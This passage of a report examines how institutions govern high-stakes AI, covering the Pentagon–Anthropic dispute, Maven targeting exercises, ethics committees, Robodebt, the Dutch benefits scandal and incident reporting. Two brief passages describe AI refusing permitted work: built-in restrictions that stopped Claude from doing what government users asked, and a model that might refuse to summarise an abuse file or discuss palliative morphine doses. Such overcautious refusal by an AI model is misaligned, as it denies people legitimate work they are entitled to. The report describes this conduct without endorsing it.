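Unclear roles also slowed the work. The DoD Inspector General found that two documents meant to define the central AI office's job were still drafts in June 2024, so other parts of the department lacked a clear account of its responsibilities. The Responsible AI Working Council, which had been the forum for coordinating the work since 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because officials were busy with a toolkit for generative AI. The toolkit was probably useful, but the people who were supposed to apply such tools had lost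 their forum for sharing what they learned. Meanwhile, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan, which was the kind of problem the council was meant to solve.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy that put the department on a "wartime footing" and called for an "AI-first" force. According to GAO, the strategy clarified that responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. It made objectivity a primary criterion for buying models, and Hegseth directed the AI office to update existing policy to match.

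Defining responsible AI as freedom from usage policies changes what an evaluator would check. An evaluator can test whether a system is reliable or whether an operator can switch it off. Freedom from usage policies depends on the vendor's terms, so a model can have it and still fail both tests. GAO still describes responsible AI as the department's way of carrying out the 2020 principles, so the new meaning exists alongside the old one and has not formally replaced it. A project lead with a deadline may find the new meaning much easier to satisfy.

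The department has serious reasons for hurrying. Rival countries are investing heavily in military AI, and a force that takes years to approve a tool may have to fight without it. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The 2022 plan also aimed at speed, but argued that soldiers adopt tools faster when they have grounds to trust them, and GAO takes a similar view. Each argument could be right in some cases. Skipping a test saves time if the tool works, but if it fails in use, the department may lose more time than it saved, and people may die.

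### Who sets the limits on a purchased tool

The new policy on vendors' terms led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models the department was using. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company allow all lawful uses by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

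The department's case rested largely on reliability, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model as well as the contract, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an operation then under way abroad. This left the department unsure whether the software would work when needed. A democratic argument also supports the department's side, because elected leaders, unlike a software company, answer for how a country fights.

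Amodei argued that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance threatens democratic freedoms. In court, Anthropic's objections were mostly about power and procedure. The law defines supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" or otherwise manipulate a product, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says that the department failed to give it the required notice, but the majority found that the department had given prompt notice and then a fair chance to contest the decision.

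On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had reached a different result on a parallel set of measures. She held that the department could stop using Claude if it disliked the terms, but could not label the company a security risk, order other agencies to cut ties with it, or bar military contractors from unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

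The courts are deciding what the government may do to a vendor that says no, not what the limits on military AI should be. An "any lawful use" term leaves those limits to the law, which is a sensible minimum but often contains little about new technology. One of the main American restraints on autonomous weapons is the department's own directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which the department can rewrite. A vendor can also change its limits when it wants a contract, and voters have no say in them.

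The institution that uses the tool should therefore set most of the limits, provided it writes them down and lets an outside body check that it keeps them. The department's argument against vendors' limits would be more persuasive if its own requirements covered more of its systems. Until they do, a vendor's refusal may be one of the few working checks, even if the vendor is badly placed to provide it.

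Civilian buyers face a smaller version of the same problem. A language model might refuse to summarise a child-abuse file or to discuss high doses of morphine for a dying patient. A hospital or agency should ask for the vendor's list of prohibited uses before signing, and its local tests should include cases that might trigger a refusal.

### What ethics committees can do

An institution that sets its own limits often asks an ethics committee to help. Committees differ most in whether anyone has to follow their advice. In the United States, when medical research is covered by the federal rules, a hospital's managers may not approve a study that the review board has rejected, though they may reject one it has approved. But a hospital that introduces a sepsis alarm as part of ordinary care usually doesn't count this as research, so the board doesn't review it.

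Most AI ethics committees can only advise. West Midlands Police has had one since 2019. It advises the chief constable and the police and crime commissioner, and publishes its papers. In 2020 it refused to support further work, in its existing form, on a tool for predicting serious violence. By then the developers had found a coding error that made the tool look far more accurate than it was, and work on it stopped. Refusing was probably easy, since few people wanted to defend a tool that didn't work. Five years later, staff at the force were using Copilot without authorisation. A committee that depends on managers to bring it proposals has little chance of catching such use.

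Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, has both followed and ignored its ethics board's advice. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

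The board's only real power seems to have been publicity, which its members could use fully only by leaving. An institution can give its committee more power than this without handing it every decision, by requiring its opinion before a high-risk tool goes live and making any executive who overrules it publish the reasons. The committee also needs the full inventory of AI uses, so that it can ask about tools nobody has brought to it. A determined executive could still go ahead, but there would be a record for an auditor or a court.

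### Whether codes of conduct change decisions

The experimental evidence for codes of conduct is discouraging, although a code is cheaper than a committee. In 2018 the software researchers Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that called for an ethical decision. Some participants first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists. Their answers did not differ significantly from the other participants' answers on any scenario. The scenarios were hypothetical, and people may behave differently when a colleague can hold them to the code.

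General moral reminders have not done much better. A 2008 experiment found that people cheated less on a paid puzzle task after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. A group of laboratories repeated it ten years later with more than 4,000 participants and did not find the effect.

Enforcing an ethics code seems to matter more than having one. In 2010 the management researchers Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined many earlier studies of unethical choices at work. Once they accounted for other features of the organisation, having a code made no detectable difference, but people in organisations that enforced their codes made fewer unethical choices. Much of this evidence came from surveys, and organisations that enforce their codes may also be better run in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

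A code is also easier to enforce when it names an action. With a rule such as "Open the source of every factual claim before you send the report", a police supervisor can pick five reports a month and ask to see the sources, whereas "Use AI responsibly" gives the supervisor nothing to check.

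## How institutions learn from trials, exercises and failures

A police supervisor who finds that an officer never opened a source can correct that officer, but the force learns only if the discovery changes how its other officers work. This requires people to notice the problem, report it and find its cause. The institution then has to change the tool, the workflow or a rule, and check that the change worked.

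Suppose a nurse notices that sepsis flags on patients who have just had surgery are nearly always false, and files a report. An analyst reads the records behind the last 60 such flags and finds two cases of sepsis. The hospital decides to hold back flags for the first 90 minutes after an operation and have a nurse examine those patients in person. Three months later, the analyst counts the remaining false flags. The analyst also reads the records of patients whose flags the hospital held back, because the new rule could hold back correct flags too.

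| Step | Where it commonly stops |
|---|---|
| Observation | Staff work around the problem and move on |
| Report | They fear blame, don't know whom to tell, or got no answer last time |
| Analysis | Reports pile up, or the investigator can't get the logs |
| Change | Only the vendor can alter the software, or a senior person defends the policy |
| Check | Everyone assumes that the repair worked |

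If each step succeeds 80% of the time, only a third of problems end in a repair that somebody has checked. The first step may be the weakest. In a 2003 study, the management researchers Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals deal with obstacles such as missing supplies. In more than 90% of cases, the nurses fixed the immediate problem and did nothing to stop it from happening again. They were busy, and a workaround helped the patient they were treating.

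### Scarlet Dragon and the Maven Smart System

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, built a fast version of this cycle into a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The series began in 2020 with a tabletop exercise in a headquarters basement, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. The corps used the exercises to develop the Maven Smart System, targeting software that NATO later bought. In an early test, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, and the system passed the location to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. Passing the target along took 743 minutes. By 2024 it took less than one minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

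*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the corps did this. Development ran in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, which started with simulations and built up to live fire. Vendor engineers worked beside the soldiers, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them. When soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved it. Soldiers also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. A single conversation could cover observation, report and analysis, so there were few points at which a problem could be missed.

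The two officers who led the work, Joe O'Callaghan of the Army and Drew Cukor of the Marines, understood military operations, AI and government procurement. Probasco calls such leaders "trilingual". Their knowledge of procurement mattered because an ordinary contract would have fixed the requirements at the start. About 70% of the money came through a research route that let the officers set new goals for each cycle. A contractor, ECS Federal, brought in other companies and dropped some of them, and the programme sometimes gave two vendors the same task to see which did better. A hospital with a three-year contract for one finished product can't switch or compare vendors this way. It also can't expect vendors to work at a loss, as some did here out of a sense of mission or interest in the problem.

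Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, widely seen as the most efficient in US military history. The corps used about 20 people, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000. This comparison measures efficiency, which is also how the corps commander judged the team. It doesn't measure how often the system mistook a lorry for a tank, how many real targets it missed, or whether a strike would have hurt civilians. An exercise against practice targets can't measure harm to civilians, and the strike on the school in Minab, in a war in which US forces used Maven, shows how much that harm matters. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war, and the study relied heavily on interviews with people who had built or used the system.

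The Army hopes that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. With 20 people sharing the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If 1% of the decisions were wrong, the unit would make ten wrong decisions an hour. Measuring speed alone would not show whether the error rate was 1% or 10%.

The corps does check accuracy. In 2024 its deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, said staff stand over analysts every 90 days to confirm whether an object the software called a tank was one, and compare the results with a 2020 baseline (AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*). He gave Maven a "C". Checking the software's detections reveals false alarms but not tanks the software missed. The few public accuracy figures are old. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, states that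 Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and the corps's analysts 84%. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, reports that accuracy could fall below 30% in desert where weather changes the landscape abruptly.

Later exercises tested more of the system around the algorithm. In December 2025, an artillery brigade practised loading rocket launchers onto aircraft while receiving targets through Maven. Breaking Defense's *Army’s Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026) reports that in the week of 30 March 2026 the corps tried out commercial data and found several faults in how data moved to and from TITAN, a new Army ground station. Officers also described supply reports that were inaccurate and 18 to 24 hours old by the time they reached headquarters. Trials before an exercise give the corps a way to reject weak sensors early. In August,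 more than 50 companies brought drone-detection equipment for the corps to examine before the September exercise, Hocson (2026) reports in *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners*.

The exercise is classified, so outsiders can't tell which of these faults the Army has fixed. One of its technicians praised Scarlet Dragon for not being "an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". That freedom helps people find unexpected problems, but without a deliverable they can easily leave a fault for the next exercise.

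Maven has meanwhile spread beyond the group that learned to use it. In a March 2026 memo, the deputy defence secretary ordered the department to make it a permanent programme by the end of September, and promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability. The memo also let officials adjust the timetable if a task would slow delivery to the troops (DefenseScoop, 2026, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*). By September more than 100,000 people were using the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Most of them will not work beside an engineer, so they need another way to report a fault and find out what happened to it. In August the Army acknowledged that its lessons are often "locked away in disconnected data silos" when it announced an AI tool meant to help soldiers find them (U.S. Army,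 2026, *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR*).

### Pilots that nobody stops

Repeated trials don't always lead to a better tool. Marta Choroszewicz and Antti Rannisto spent nearly 18 months observing a Finnish public organisation develop a language-model tool for specialists who decide benefit claims. The tool was supposed to help them find their way through scattered guidance documents that kept changing. The University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration* reports that the tool never became accurate, precise or consistent enough to do what its developers promised, but the project continued from one test to the next.

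*Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026) identifies nine justifications that kept work on the tool going. Five were that the tool would save time, save money, make work easier for staff and treat citizens more fairly, and that people wanted it. The other four presented speed, boldness and experiment as good in themselves and setbacks as part of learning. The paper explains that the combination of efficiency, staff well-being and fairness was especially persuasive in a Nordic welfare state. Anyone who doubted the tool could seem to oppose all three.

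When the tool gave poor answers, the team increasingly attributed them to the specialists' prompts, the formatting of the documents, or the organisation's readiness for AI. Some of these explanations may have been right. But because nobody knew exactly why the tool failed, the team could not say what result would justify stopping. The team also expected newer language models to solve the problem, but Choroszewicz and Rannisto report that this expectation proved wrong several times.

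This was one project, and a later model might have succeeded. Scarlet Dragon would also have looked hopeless after its first attempt, which took 743 minutes, and one soldier said early on that the technology didn't work. The difference is that the corps timed its attempts from the start and could see the time fall. Before a pilot begins, an organisation needs to choose a similar measure and decide what result would end the pilot.

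The Finnish team could have collected 200 real questions and had senior claims specialists agree on the correct answers. It could then have required the tool to get 190 of them right with ordinary staff typing the prompts, so that the result would reflect any bad prompting. The specialists, who would have to deal with any errors, would mark the answers. The team would also need to measure how long staff took with and without the tool, because an accurate answer that takes ten minutes to check may save no time.

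The plan should also limit the number of attempts. A tool that is right 92% of the time has about a 7% chance of getting at least 190 of 200 questions right by luck. If the team can try five times, with fresh questions each time, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 30%. The plan could, for example, end the pilot and withdraw its budget after a second failure. Supporters of a better model could still apply for a new pilot, but they would have to explain what had changed.

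A team working to fixed criteria may neglect anything the criteria leave out. Fixed criteria also work badly at a very early stage, when nobody knows what the tool might be good for. An institution can address this by asking only for measured progress while the tool runs on old or invented cases, and requiring it to reach the pass mark before using it on real claims.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

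Two governments continued harmful benefits schemes for years after people had warned them. Only one of the schemes used a learned model.

| | Robodebt (Australia) | Childcare benefits (Netherlands) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple automation | Comparing tax and benefit records, averaging annual pay, raising debts | Routine processing of applications and payments |
| Learned model | None | A risk score that selected applications for checking |
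| Human policy | Recipients had to disprove the debt | Full repayment for small mistakes, investigations of whole groups of parents |

Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, took a person's annual pay from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The tax office's total of A$26,000 averages out at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat the person as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Officials used to examine the file and ask employers before they raised a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find old payslips to prove the calculation wrong. The government wrongly took A$721 million from around 400,000 people, according to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*.

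Staff saw the problem early. In 2014, while the scheme was still a proposal, an assistant director, Tenille Collins, raised concerns about the lack of testing (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Late that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with social security law, according to the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. The scheme went ahead. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people and retired in 2017 after nobody acted (The Canberra Times). That year a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, neither appealed the rulings nor changed the scheme. The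 tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't use them.

Some officials also kept information from people who could have acted. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for cabinet. It found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had also engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation, according to *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by the independent MP Kate Chaney. The commission cleared the other four people it investigated. It had at first declined to investigate anyone, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence.

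After the Ombudsman's 2017 report, Human Services improved its letters and made it easier to reach someone by phone. Argyris would have called this single-loop learning, because the averaging itself continued. A later conduct inquiry found that the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, had failed to respond properly to whistleblowers and had created a culture that prevented scrutiny (The New Daily, 2024). The royal commission called the legal teams of both departments "compromised" (Neilson, 2023, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). The Social Services legal team had warned about averaging in 2014, but in September 2017 it sought advice to justify the practice while others questioned whether it was lawful.

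The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, in cases that went back to the mid-2000s. A parent who had missed a small payment or lost a document could have to repay a whole year's childcare benefit, often more than €10,000. From 2013 the authority also used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for risk. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications but received no explanation of the scores, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model made some parents more likely to be checked, but the ruinous debts came from the repayment rule. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but the parents it selected would still have faced the same rule.

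In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation. The same year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote a memo that also recommended compensating the parents. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo did not become public for more than three years. Parents who went to court usually lost, because the highest administrative court accepted the full-repayment rule until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed the courts and parliament as well as the government and the tax authority.

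In both countries, a warning from the government's own lawyers therefore wasn't enough, and the managers who received the complaints were defending the programme. An agency could reduce this risk by sending every written warning that a scheme may be unlawful to its auditor as well as its managers, and requiring a written answer by a set date. The auditor also needs direct access to the files, since the Australian cases show that officials may give an investigator a false account.

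Australia stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, and in 2020 it cancelled the debts based on averaging. Its royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, and Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation in March 2026. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government offered affected parents at least €30,000 each, allowed smaller repayments for small mistakes, and set up a public register of algorithms. Of these measures, the smaller repayments probably most help a parent who makes an error today. The register lets journalists and researchers ask about a risk model sooner, but only if the agency lists it.

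### What aviation does with near misses

Both inquiries came after years of harm. Institutions can learn earlier from near misses, which are errors that somebody caught or that happened to hurt nobody. For example, a benefits official might notice just before signing that an AI summary has left out the word "not", an error the next official may overlook.

Civil aviation learned from a crash to collect reports of near misses. On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an approach to a Washington airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

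The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what happened.
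2. Specialists at NASA read the report and may call the reporter to ask for details.
3. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name.
4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. It adds reports to a public database that anyone can search for patterns.

Someone who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. This gives people a reason to report honest mistakes. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, so it doesn't excuse recklessness.

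NASA's reporting system has limits that would also apply to a similar system for AI. Because reports are voluntary, a rise in their number may reflect more danger or only more willingness to report. NASA also can't order anyone to act on an alert. But many airlines fly the same aircraft into the same airports, so thousands of crews can learn from one crew's mistake. Commercial AI products are similar in that many organisations can use the same one. Hundreds of hospitals ran Epic's first sepsis model, and a nurse's report from one of them could have prompted the others to check for cases it had missed.

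### AI incident reporting in 2025 and 2026

Nothing comparable covers AI in high-stakes decisions. The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, draws mostly on news stories, so it contains few failures that nurses or other staff caught in time. News reports also rarely establish the cause. The OECD's AI-written summary of the West Midlands football case, for example, blamed Copilot for a ban that the police had already wanted. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting format with 29 criteria, which would make incidents easier to compare if institutions chose to use it.

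Compulsory schemes are narrower. US hospitals must tell the FDA and the manufacturer when a medical device may have contributed to a death, but a sepsis tool that runs as general decision support may not count as a device. In 2025 Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues studied the FDA's reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was not good enough to judge their safety. The system was designed for equipment that breaks, and an AI tool that fails to flag a patient may leave no sign that it failed. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the vendor and the authorities, but that duty has been postponed to December 2027 or later and doesn't cover most near misses.

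Institutions also have good reasons to keep quiet about faults. A written report that an alarm missed a patient may become evidence in the family's lawsuit. Vendors are vague about their products because they fear competitors and public-records requests. The same fear discourages reports of faults, and a vendor may put a confidentiality clause in the contract. Armed forces can classify the whole subject. An employee who notices a fault may have approved the tool, and so have a personal reason not to report it.

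A 2005 US law already addresses the first of these worries. It lets hospitals send safety reports to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses them, and courts generally can't use those reports as evidence. Families can still get the original medical records, so the law protects the hospital's analysis without hiding what happened to the patient. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events. Patient safety organisations could receive these reports. The recommendation is the closest US health care has come to applying aviation's model to AI, though its main weakness is that hospitals can choose not to report.

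Contracts can also stop customers from sharing what they learn about faults. US rules bar makers of certified health-record software from using contracts to silence customers about usability and security, but these rules may not cover a fraud tool or a stand-alone AI product. A buyer can ask for a clause that lets it report faults and the affected version numbers to other customers and regulators, and it should refuse any clause that forbids this.

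Staff should be able to report a problem internally in a minute or two. The form might ask only for the tool, the case number, what went wrong and how somebody noticed, since the version and inputs can be taken from the log. Somebody should then tell the reporter what was done, even if nothing has been done yet, because people who hear nothing tend to stop reporting. These reports supplement routine performance alarms, which can't detect a fault that nobody thought to measure.

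### Local experiments and the Army's VECTOR tool

Staff who find faults sometimes build their own fixes, and the institution then has to decide how much of this to allow. In early 2026 a message in Army circles promoted VECTOR, an AI application to help soldiers write performance evaluations and prepare for promotion boards. One non-commissioned officer had built it on Army Vantage, an official data platform made by Palantir. The Army suspended it within days for a "compliance review", according to DefenseScoop's *Meet VECTOR*. The message claimed that VECTOR used historical promotion-board data, but an Army spokesperson denied that it had access to such data.

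The message implied that a soldier had put sensitive records into an unapproved tool. If the Army was right, however, soldiers may have been taking career advice that was falsely presented as based on past boards' decisions. Carlton Haelig, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, considered the incident fairly minor and even a sign of "a healthy ecosystem". But evaluations help determine promotions and therefore pay, so VECTOR was closer to a high-stakes use than an ordinary office tool is.

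The Army's leaders had been encouraging such experiments. At Fort Bragg, Warrant Officer Charles Davis of the 82nd Airborne Division had built tools in Maven that combine personnel, equipment and property records to show how ready a battalion is to deploy. DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools* quotes Davis as saying "no one told me I couldn't". The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, praised both Davis's tools and VECTOR as examples of soldiers' ingenuity, and said VECTOR had been "briefly taken offline" for a standard review. He wants a "safe playground" where soldiers can experiment within set limits and under monitoring.

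That approach has a lot to recommend it. Soldiers know which chores waste their time, and a central office might take a year to approve what Davis built himself. The Army could also suspend VECTOR quickly because it ran on an official platform. A first sergeant told DefenseScoop it would be naive to think soldiers weren't already using AI to write evaluations. If they use private chatbots, the Army can't review those tools or switch them off, and a total ban would probably push more soldiers to use them.

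Soldiers need to know where the limits are before they reach them, though. An institution could let anyone build a tool for their own team with invented or non-sensitive data. The builder would have to register it and get a review before it used personal records, spread beyond the team or influenced a decision about somebody's career. Under that rule, VECTOR's builder would have needed a review before advertising it across the Army. When a review ends, the institution should also publish the reasons for its decision in a form that other builders can use. The Army did not explain in its statements to DefenseScoop what its review of VECTOR had found, so the next sergeant with a similar idea has little guidance.
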